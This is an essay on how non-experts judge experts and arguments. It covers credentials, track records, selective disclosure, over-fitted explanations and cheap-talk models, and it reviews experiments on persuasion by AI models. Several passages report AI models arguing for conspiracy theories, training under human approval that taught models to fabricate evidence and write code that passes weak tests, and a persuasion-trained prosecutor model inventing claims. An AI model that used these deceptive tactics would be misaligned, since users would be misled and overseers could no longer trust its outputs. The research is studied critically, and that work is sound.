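One reason to doubt Goldman's examples is that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose a patient thinks a dentist is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or bad, and right half the time. If he initially thinks a claim about his tooth is as likely to be true as false, hearing it from her should make him 70% confident in it. He then learns that a colleague repeats everything she says, and that colleagues are three times as likely to follow a good dentist as a bad one. She is now 75% likely to be good, so his confidence in the claim should rise to 80%, even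 though the colleague never looked at the tooth.

Goldman's formula still holds in this example, because the follower is more likely to agree with the dentist when she is right. But the example shows that someone can add evidence without thinking about the question himself. It also suggests that a patient should care about why people follow an expert, since those who follow her because she pays them would add no evidence.

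A deceiver can manufacture agreement or attack agreement that is genuine. Levy notes that people who deny climate change often accept that most scientists disagree with them but attribute this to groupthink. To answer this charge, a novice would need to know how much scientists should depend on each other. Some dependence is proper, since a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and co-authors often can't replicate each other's work. Levy argues that only someone with expertise in the field can tell when such dependence is excessive.

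### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them do so when a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they accept. Credentials can help a novice tell a dentist from an impostor, but they help less when both speakers are dentists.

Guerrero describes several ways to abuse credentials. People can set up sham institutions to award them, and some industries have created their own "peer-reviewed" journals. A speaker can also use a real qualification in one subject to sound authoritative about another that novices can't distinguish from it. Even good credentials are weak evidence of honesty, because professions usually punish only flagrant misconduct. Levy adds that both sides in long-running disputes tend to have impressive credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences,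 became an ally of campaigners who knowingly promoted a false account of climate change.

If exactly one of two experts has a reason to mislead, Goldman thinks the novice should prefer the other. To show that interests matter, he cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't show that anyone lied, since companies may have sponsored studies of drugs they expected to do well, or left disappointing results unpublished. Still, a reader who can't assess the studies has good reason to discount the favourable ones that a company paid for.

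Learning about an expert's interests helps less when every expert has them. Guerrero points out that patients already know dentists make money from fillings, so a formal disclosure would hardly change their beliefs. A deceiver can also accuse honest rivals of bias. People who deny climate change say that climate scientists want grants and prestige. This is partly true, and Levy thinks a novice would struggle to show that these motives distort climate science less than industry money distorts the case against it. The corrupting influence of money can also be hard to recognise, as when the tobacco industry funded research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

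A novice can be reassured if she can see that an expert will suffer for being wrong. Guerrero gives the example of Chinese airline officials who were responsible for protecting their company's computers against the millennium bug and were on a plane as the year 2000 began. Passengers didn't need to understand the software to see that these officials had a strong reason to get it right.

### Predictions that come true

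Goldman places most hope in track records. A novice who can't judge an expert's present answer can sometimes judge her past ones, because whether a statement is esoteric, meaning that novices can't check it, depends on who is assessing it and when. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, novices can infer that she has a method of knowing that they lack.

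Repairs work in the same way. A car owner may not know what will fix his engine, but he can see whether it starts after the mechanic has finished. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor must choose among tens of thousands of medicines. Once a novice has verified a few experts, he has some reason to trust the people they trained and the colleagues they recommend.

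A deceiver can fake a good record by hiding his failures. Suppose a fraudster sends stock market predictions to 3,200 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. He then does the same with only those who received the correct prediction, and continues for five rounds in total. At the end, 100 people have seen him get five predictions right in a row, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. These people have checked every prediction they received, but they don't know about the letters to everyone else.

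An honest record can mislead too, if most of the questions were easy. An expert might correctly answer 90 questions that anyone in her field would get right, and five of ten hard yes-or-no questions. Her score is 95%, but she does no better than chance on the hard questions. Experts are most likely to disagree about hard questions, so a novice should ignore the easy ones when comparing records, but he may not know which those were.

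A novice can't always tell from the results whether an expert was right. Levy observes that if new brake pads work well, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. In other cases, the experts can't agree on what happened. Researchers have estimated that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries. But there is also evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall during a recession. If experts still disagree about how the recession affected deaths, a novice can't easily use that effect to score their predictions.

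Levy also argues that track records are least useful in the disputes where people most need them. If a record were public and easy to read, people would probably have used it to settle the dispute already. This seems right about famous controversies, but it applies less to choosing a mechanic, where someone may not have asked friends about the mechanics' records yet.

Guerrero suggests checking an expert's record of honesty as well as her record of success. A novice may be able to find out that an expert has faked data, quoted opponents out of context, refused to disclose her methods or kept repeating a claim without answering its critics. This is some of the most useful evidence against a deceiver because it bears on sincerity. But such records are often patchy, experts try to manage their public image, and a deceiver who hasn't been caught has a clean record. Goldman also notes that a juror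 can't leave the courtroom to investigate.

### Fields with no outside test

A novice can judge experts by their track records only if he can recognise some of their results. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an average adult can assess, and "subtle" if it doesn't. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. That gives a passenger reason to trust the field's licences and peer review, even though he can't follow an engineer's calculations. Number theory is probably subtle, since most people can't tell a good proof from nonsense.

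A subtle field can gain credibility when an obvious one relies on it. Most people can't assess particle physics, but they know that nuclear reactors and bombs work, and the engineers who build these rely on particle physicists. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a cognitive island, where only experts can identify other experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. High finance before the mortgage crash may have come close, because outsiders found it hard to check.

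When people cannot check advice independently, they choose advisers with the same judgement that the advisers are supposed to improve. Someone with fairly good moral judgement may pick an adviser who improves it, while a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick one who makes his worse. Nguyen calls the result of the bad choice a runaway echo chamber, and thinks it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious. A deceiver can exploit this by agreeing with a novice's mistakes, which makes the deceiver look wise to the novice.

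Even within one field, a novice can also find some of an expert's work easy to judge and some of it hard. If a dentist treats an abscess and the pain stops, the patient can see that something worked. Whether a small patch in the enamel needs a filling is much harder for him to judge, even afterwards. He may trust the dentist about the patch because she helped with the abscess, and a dishonest dentist can exploit that trust.

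### What people do with good and bad experts

Several experiments test whether people know what to look for in an expert. *In What Way Are You Qualified?* (Martire, 2023) describes one in which people eligible for jury service read the opinion of an expert in forensic gait analysis, who compares a suspect's movements with those of a criminal in recorded images. The researchers varied eight things, including the expert's training, accuracy, evidence and trustworthiness, whether other experts agreed, and whether the field's methods work. Fifty people gave an expert who was strong on all eight a persuasiveness rating of 88.4 out of 100. In a parallel study, a different group of 50 gave a weak expert 15.4.

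Australian magistrates responded similarly. Ten who saw the strong expert gave an average rating of 64.5, while 15 who saw an expert with poor training, accuracy and trustworthiness gave 8.58. Sixteen magistrates asked for more information, and nearly all their requests concerned one of the eight attributes. The groups were small, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results count against the idea that novices have no sense of what makes an expert reliable. However, the researchers told the participants how good the experts were. A deceiver would try to describe himself the way the researchers described the strong expert, and these experiments do not show that people would notice.

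In laboratory studies by Younan and Martire (2021), people responded favourably to both high-quality and low-quality expert evidence. Quality made some difference, but so did how likeable the expert was. In surveys, jurors, judges and lawyers also say they prefer experts who draw firm conclusions. Genuine experts tend to be cautious about doing so, so a deceiver who is willing to sound certain has an advantage.

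People also seem to overlook whether an expert's whole field is reliable. Only about 8% of the magistrates' requests concerned this. Courts have continued to admit bite-mark comparisons, although a panel of US presidential advisers concluded in 2016 that the technique was far from accurate or repeatable. *Up to the Courts* describes critics who say that jurors give experts too much weight when they hear nothing concrete about uncertainty and error. Misapplied forensic science contributed to more than half of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned.

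Martire's title comes from the film *My Cousin Vinny*, in which Mona Lisa Vito, an unemployed hairdresser, testifies as an expert on cars. In 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then US deputy attorney general, used her as an example of why we can rely on juries to assess experts. Vito admits that she is not an expert on tyre marks, but she testifies about them after her answer to a trick question about a Chevrolet engine persuades everyone that she knows about cars. Martire points out that neither Rosenstein nor most of the audience seems to have noticed or minded. Vito is honest and right, but a deceiver could also pass a test in one subject and then make claims about another.

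### Should novices stop trying?

Levy thinks philosophers should stop looking for a method novices can use to choose between experts. When an expert tries to settle a question in someone else's field, philosophers call it epistemic trespassing and regard the results as unreliable. A novice who decides that experts are too close to one another for their consensus to be trusted, or that a source of funding is harmless, is doing much the same with even less training.

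Levy argues that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the experts they employ, while someone who trusts a less reliable institution will trust its experts. A person who denies climate change has typically checked credentials already, and telling him to check again won't help. Levy would rather change the information environment, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

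This is a convincing account of why public controversies last so long, but it is too pessimistic about ordinary choices. A patient who knows no dentistry can ask a second dentist for her opinion without telling her what the first one said, which makes their agreement more informative. People can also trust some experts without relying on someone else's word, because they can see for themselves that planes stay in the air and broken cars start again.

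A field's visible successes are usually not enough to show a novice whom to trust on a disputed claim within it, so he has to ask other experts who is reliable on that particular question. If they disagree, he again has to choose between experts.

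## Why can a false argument convince as well as a true one?

A patient who can't decide which dentist to trust could try to judge their arguments instead. For some questions, true claims have an advantage over false ones when speakers argue for them rather than just assert them. But in recent experiments, speakers have often moved people about as far towards false conclusions as towards true ones.

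### The case that arguments favour truth

The best-known defence of this hope comes from the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier. They think people evolved to reason mainly to persuade each other and to evaluate each other's attempts. A listener who doesn't trust a speaker will ignore his unsupported claims even when they are true, which leaves both of them worse off. An argument avoids this problem by letting the listener judge the content without trusting the source. In their view, people are lazy and biased when they argue for their own side but fairly demanding when they assess what others say, so good arguments tend to win.

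Judging an answer by how convincing the argument for it is works very well for some questions. Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10p. Even a known liar could convince them that it costs 5p, by pointing out that a 10p ball would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. Nobody could argue equally well for 10p, because any listener who can add would find the mistake. For puzzles like this, a convincing argument is therefore far more likely to exist for a true answer than for a false one.

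*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same reasoning might extend to questions of fact. True claims usually have more and better evidence than false ones. If strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do, a speaker with a true claim should have an advantage, even when AI models make arguments almost effortless to produce.

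However, this works only if the listener can assess the premises and the steps between them. A patient can often check only whether a dentist's premises sound plausible and agree with what the patient already believes. A false premise can pass both tests, and a deceiver can choose premises that do, while an honest dentist has to use the true ones, which may be complicated or strange. Costello and colleagues raise the possibility that a speaker who is free to invent evidence will be more persuasive than one who isn't.

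### Choosing which facts to show

A judge who can check every premise may still be deceived, because he hears only the premises the speaker chose. As an invented example, suppose twenty independent facts bear on whether a company is sound. Each fact has a 60% chance of looking favourable if the company is sound and a 40% chance if it isn't, so a favourable fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. This company is unsound, and eight of the twenty facts look favourable, the average for an unsound company.

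A promoter has time to present eight of the twenty facts about a company. He picks the favourable ones, all of them true. An investor who starts out 50% confident that the company is sound and treats the eight facts as a random selection will multiply his odds by 1.5 for each fact and end up 96% confident. If he had seen all twenty, he would have been only 16% confident.

An investor who knows what the promoter is doing learns only that at least eight of the twenty facts are favourable. This is true of 98% of sound companies and 58% of unsound ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.7 and his confidence should rise to 63%. If there were forty facts to choose from, almost every unsound company would have at least eight favourable ones, and the presentation would be almost no evidence of soundness. Checking the eight facts again doesn't help, because the investor needs to know how many others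 there were, and the promoter may be the only person who can tell him.

Costello and colleagues tested how well accurate statements can persuade people of a false claim. Across four studies, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then had a typed conversation with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

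In the second study, the researchers let the model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) lie, and 22.8% of its checkable claims in favour of the theories were false. In the third study, they told it to use only accurate arguments, and this share fell to 5.9%. In about one conversation in seven, the model then failed to argue for the theory, often because it started to present the facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as when it was free to lie. Lies made the false case more persuasive, but it seems to have kept most of its effect with far fewer of them.

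A false argument can mislead people with mostly true statements, which is paltering on a large scale. For example, someone who wants to suggest that a government staged an attack can truthfully describe other occasions when governments lied to start wars. A fact-checker who goes through the argument line by line will find little to object to.

### A story that fits the facts too well

A speaker can also mislead a judge who already has all the facts by giving him a false explanation of them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies this mathematically. It assumes that a judge who hears several explanations adopts the one that makes the known facts most probable, given what he believed beforehand. This seems close to what people mean when they say a story makes sense.

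Suppose a fund had two bad years followed by three good ones, and an investor wants to know how likely next year is to be good. (Schwartzstein and Sunderam use an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded, but the arithmetic is the same.) In truth, the fund has the same chance θ of success every year. The investor doesn't know θ and initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. To find the probability of this exact record, he averages over all those values:

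∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60

With this prior, the forecast for next year is the number of good years plus one, divided by the number of years plus two. That gives 4/7, or 57%.

The fund's salesman then says that new managers took over after the second year, so the first two years no longer matter. On this story the fund had one unknown success rate under the old managers and a separate one under the new managers, and the probability of the record is the product of two averages:

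∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The forecast now uses only the three good years, so it rises to 4/5, or 80%. The salesman's story fits the record five times better than the truth does, even if he made it up, so the investor adopts it even though he started with the correct explanation.

What he has overlooked is that the salesman saw the record before deciding when the managers changed. There were four places to put the change, and the salesman picked the best one:

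| When the managers changed | Probability of the record | Forecast for next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1/60 | 57% |
| After year 1 | 1/40 | 67% |
| After year 2 | 1/12 | 80% |
| After year 3 | 1/36 | 75% |
| After year 4 | 1/60 | 67% |

If the investor has no independent evidence of when a change happened, he should judge the idea of a change by its average fit over the four possible dates, which is about 0.038. That is 2.3 times the fit of the true explanation, down from five times. He should also consider how often funds change in this way. If one in ten does, the record raises the chance that this one did from 10% to about 20%, and the right forecast is about 61% instead of 80%. An investor who makes these corrections is hardly misled, but to make them he has to think of the stories that the salesman could have told and didn't.

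Schwartzstein and Sunderam's judge doesn't do this. He can assess stories but not come up with them, much as an audience can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write one. He also has no prior opinion about which kinds of story are likely, and doesn't allow for the speaker's freedom to choose one after seeing the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend this last assumption by pointing out that even social scientists struggle to allow for that freedom, and that experimental economists only recently began to register their hypotheses in advance. They also find that their main results hold, at least qualitatively, when the judge is more suspicious of biased speakers or averages over several explanations.

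A speaker can't make a judge believe just anything in this way. If a story makes the known facts unsurprising, those facts give the judge little reason to change his mind. For example, nobody could persuade a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw. Players like James are extremely rare, so the shot could support that conclusion only if it were nearly impossible for anyone else, and the fan knows that many players make free throws.

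The truth is hardest to defend when it fits the facts badly, which happens whenever the facts are largely due to luck. If an honest adviser says that a fund's results are mostly random, any particular record looks improbable under that explanation. A dishonest salesman can often find a pattern in the record and tell a false story that explains it better. More data may not help, because a longer record gives the salesman more points at which to claim that everything changed.

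Telling the judge the true explanation isn't enough either, since the investor in the example had it from the start. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition drives speakers towards stories that fit the past too closely. The judge then regards the facts as unsurprising and hardly moves from his original opinion. An honest speaker may even do better with a false story that leads to the right belief than with the true one, because a rival could easily find a story that fits better than the truth. This is a theoretical result, and a real investor might ask who the previous managers were, but that would mean checking the story, which the investor may have no way to do.

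### The feeling of having understood

Nobody can investigate everything thoroughly, so people need some sign that they have done enough. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that they often rely on a feeling of clarity, the sense that they now understand. This is usually reasonable, because the feeling tends to come with real understanding. But a speaker can produce the feeling without the understanding. A conspiracy theory, for example, explains many events with one simple idea and has a ready answer to most objections. A deceiver can use this feeling to get the judge to stop asking questions.

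*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In 18,978 text conversations, mostly about UK policy questions, AI models, ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters tried to change people's minds. The researchers didn't compare true conclusions with false ones, so the experiments can't show whether true ones are more persuasive, but they did fact-check the speakers' claims.

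Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot correlated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If people use that feeling to decide when to stop asking questions, it doesn't protect them from false information.

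The number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy. Across 13 groups of speakers, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Those are correlations between a small number of averages, so the researchers also made some of the AI models roughly match the debaters' message length, about 50 words, and reply time. The models then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, to the same level as that of debaters with extra coaching. Listeners' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were fell almost twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that an earlier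 large experiment also found that factual richness contributed more to AI persuasion than tailoring the message to the listener.

The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spent writing his own messages. A listener who could check any one of the claims would not have had time to check them all. Each added claim gives the judge more to check, and a speaker can invent a statistic with much less effort than the judge needs to find out that it's wrong.

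In the first of four studies, Costello and colleagues found that people rated the AI's arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). People also said the arguments in favour told them more they hadn't heard before. A false claim can easily be new to someone because nobody has had grounds to make it. It's unclear how general the difference in ratings is, because the overall ratings favoured the arguments against the theories when the researchers pooled all four studies.

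Language models that act as judges may be influenced in a similar way. In Agarwal and Khanna (2025), *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, one copy of a small model explained a true answer neutrally, and a second copy defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally. A third copy judged between them and sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Because the two speakers differed in manner as well as in truth, this mostly shows that the manner of an argument can affect the judge's choice.

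### Arguing for the right and the wrong answer

Researchers can measure whether truth has an advantage by having the same speaker argue for right answers on some occasions and wrong ones on others. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz, which had ten two-choice questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts of future events. Some took it alone, while others chatted with another participant or an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

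At first sight, truth won easily. When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time, but they chose the wrong answer only 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. This comparison is misleading, because people who took the quiz alone were already right on about 70% of the questions. An argument for the right answer often told them what they already thought. Comparing each group's accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone gives a different picture:

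| Persuader | Correct answers without a persuader | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (second study) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

(With only two possible answers, accuracy should be the same as the rate at which people follow truthful advice, so it's odd that Liu and colleagues report 82.4% for one and 88.6% for the other. The comparison with the solo group still seems the better guide.)

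The human persuaders raised and lowered accuracy by the same 7.8 points. The AI models lowered it by more than they raised it, but they had more room to lower it, since accuracy can't rise above 100%. Converting the percentages to odds largely corrects for this. Claude's arguments for right answers multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0, and its arguments for wrong answers divided them by about 1.9. These are rough calculations from averages, but they suggest that the arguments were about equally strong on both sides. Right answers still had the advantage because quiz takers already knew something about the questions.

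Costello and colleagues' participants had no such head start, because they had picked theories they were unsure about. In the first study, their belief averaged 55 on a scale from 0 to 100 before the conversation. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. In the second study, the standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant in either study.

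The fourth study used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people further towards the theories than away from them (23.2 points against 17.1), and Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite (16.1 against 25.3). Grok 4 was roughly even. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories and often argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince. GPT-5.2's behaviour is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the people who talked to it were any better at recognising a false argument.

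Neither experiment establishes what makes an argument persuasive. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage over people may have come partly from words of great conviction, such as "completely" and "totally". But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI models were more persuasive than the human speakers despite using fewer of these words. Learning to distrust a confident tone would therefore probably do little to protect a judge.

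### Training speakers to win approval

Speakers may also learn to mislead without anyone asking them to. Developers commonly train AI models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one, this process rewards both.

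In an early experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They then gave people three minutes to check each story answer and ten to check each program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model, and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose by about 18 percentage points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

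A later critique casts doubt on whether ordinary training would do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models had never seen the stories. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which was too little to answer about 87% of the questions. When the critics reran the experiment with one of the reward models, using a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

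The reward model in the original experiment was mistakenly not given the story, so it was judging answers it could not check and could only reward those that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer language model but removed the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They also removed the stories from the model being trained, so this result doesn't show how much the reward model's lack of information contributed by itself. Training improved accuracy a great deal only when both models were given the story.

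More recent work has trained models directly on persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor, given a fixed list of evidence, and a larger one played the juror. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, and never told it to lie. After 100 rounds of training against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor invented more than six claims per trial, compared with about one at the start.

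Many of these inventions may not have been deliberate. The researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the inventions, and they did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. They seem more like the bluffer who vouches for the bridge without knowing whether it is safe than like a liar. A judge who looked for signs of conscious deceit might therefore find none, even in a speaker whose training had made it much less truthful.

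Honest tactics such as logical appeals, like dishonest ones, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward didn't distinguish between the two. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic more than halved their number but made the models considerably less persuasive, and it reduced threats and pressure more than distortion. The juror was a language model, so these experiments don't show how often such claims would fool a person. The researchers also didn't compare trials of guilty and innocent defendants.

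### Where truth does better

In these experiments, true arguments did not consistently move people further on average than false ones when people knew little about the subject. But in Costello and colleagues' first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a conspiracy theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. Perhaps a true argument sometimes gives a person a fact that settles the question, which a false argument can rarely do. The researchers noticed this difference only after seeing the data, but they found it again in the fourth study.

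People also do better when they can recognise some of the speaker's false claims. During Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's arguments for wrong answers became steadily less persuasive, while its arguments for right answers showed no significant decline. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People seem to have recognised a bad argument about something they knew and then trusted Claude less about other things. But the researchers picked at random the wrong answers that Claude had to argue for, whereas a deceiver can choose what to lie about.

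Corrections worked well too. After the conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, then had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. So the false arguments did no lasting damage, at least when they were corrected immediately. But the participants had the researchers' word that the first speaker had deceived them, and a judge who hears two speakers accuse each other of lying has no such assurance about either one.

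Truth had its largest advantage when Costello and colleagues asked people what they would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and estimated how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After arguments for the theory, it rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok or Gemini, and none of those increases was statistically significant. The posts were imaginary, so real behaviour might differ. But the gap was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side, so better arguments alone can't explain it. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

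## When do a speaker's interests leave their words informative?

Reputation is only one of the interests that affect what a speaker says, and so how much a judge can learn from it. Economists model this by assuming that the judge knows what the speaker might want and allows for it. They look for an equilibrium, in which neither the speaker nor the judge would gain by changing only their own behaviour. The results depend heavily on whether the speaker can lie freely or can only choose which true things to reveal.

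### Talk that costs nothing

Suppose a manager knows how much his company ought to invest, and the shareholders have to decide. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, uses this example to explain "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. The right investment, s, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The shareholders want the actual investment, a, to equal s. The manager enjoys running a bigger company, so he wants it to be s + b, where b measures his bias. Each side loses the square of the distance from what it wants:

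shareholders' loss = (a − s)²

manager's loss = (a − s − b)²

A manager with a bias of 0.1 wants shareholders to believe a number 0.1 higher than the truth. If the truth were 0.5 and they believed every number he gave them, he would say 0.6. If they learned to subtract 0.1, he would say 0.7. No exact report from him can therefore be credible, though a vague one can be.

Suppose he says only whether s is below or above some cut c. Shareholders who hear "below" invest c/2, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" invest (1 + c)/2. For the manager to be honest on both sides of the cut, he must be indifferent between the two messages when s is exactly c. The investment he wants, c + b, must then lie halfway between the two he can get:

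c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the shareholders invest 0.15 after a low report or 0.65 after a high one. If the right figure is 0.2, the manager would like 0.3. An honest report gets him 0.15, which is 0.15 less than he wants, while exaggerating gets him 0.65, which is 0.35 more. He tells the truth because the only lie available would move the investment further from the amount he wants.

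A smaller bias allows finer reports. These figures follow from the formulas in Jiang's lecture:

| Bias b | Most precise credible report | Reduction in shareholders' expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | One of seven ranges | 96% |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0% |

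As the bias grows, the lower range shrinks, and at 1/4 it disappears. At that point, a manager whose company should invest nothing wants 0.25, which is halfway between the 0 he would get by admitting the truth and the 0.5 he would get by saying the same as everyone else. With any larger bias he prefers to exaggerate, so every manager says the same thing and the shareholders learn nothing.

The manager doesn't gain from this on average. His expected loss equals the shareholders' plus b², so he too would be better off if they could believe more precise reports. But he can't stop himself from exaggerating once he knows the answer.

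In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed that, for a broad class of preferences like these, speakers always end up reporting only the range that contains the truth. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021), Kono and Kandori found incorrect statements in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

A dentist who wants to drill whatever the state of the tooth is less informative than a biased manager. If any form of words made patients more likely to agree, he would use it on all of them, so it would tell them nothing about their teeth. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Cheap Talk* that no equilibrium is informative when the judge has two possible actions and the speaker always wants the same one, or when the speaker's gain is always the judge's loss. Even shared interests don't guarantee communication, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which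 the judge ignores the speaker and the speaker therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful.

A speaker who only wants a sale can still be informative about which product is better. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and earns the same from either. He can credibly say which one is better, because he doesn't care which the buyer chooses. If the value of each product, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and helps the buyer too. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since a seller with even a slight private preference between the products might base his advice on that instead.

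Uncertainty about the speaker's interests can make some messages more credible than others. Jiang describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which an investor doesn't know whether a stock analyst shares his interests or wants to push up the price. The analyst can credibly report bad news but not good news, because an analyst who wanted to push up the price would also report good news.

### Why silence counts as bad news

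The judge can learn much more if the speaker has verifiable evidence, which he can show or withhold but can't forge. Suppose a mechanic has graded used cars from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and a car is worth £1,000 times its grade. Every seller has the mechanic's report and can show it for free. Buyers know this and pay what they expect the car to be worth.

1. If no seller showed the report, buyers would pay the average, £3,000. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 could get more by showing theirs, so they do.
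2. A silent seller must now have grade 1, 2 or 3. Buyers offer him the new average, £2,000, so sellers with grade 3 show their reports.
3. Silence now means grade 1 or 2, which is worth £1,500 on average, so sellers with grade 2 show theirs.
4. Only grade 1 is left. Buyers know what silence means and pay £1,000.

Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proves it for a salesman who can be vague or conceal facts but can't misreport them, and he credits Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman can always reveal all the facts, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer less optimistic than the full facts would. The buyer is therefore never too pessimistic. Since a rational buyer also can't be too optimistic on average, he must be right every time. The salesman gains nothing by hiding facts, even though he would like to deceive.

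This is a remarkable result, because the buyer needs no trust in the salesman's character. It does need strong assumptions about the evidence, though.

If sellers can forge reports for free, they will all show a grade 5. Buyers then pay £3,000 whatever grade they see, and a seller with a genuine grade 5 loses £2,000 because he can't prove his report is real.

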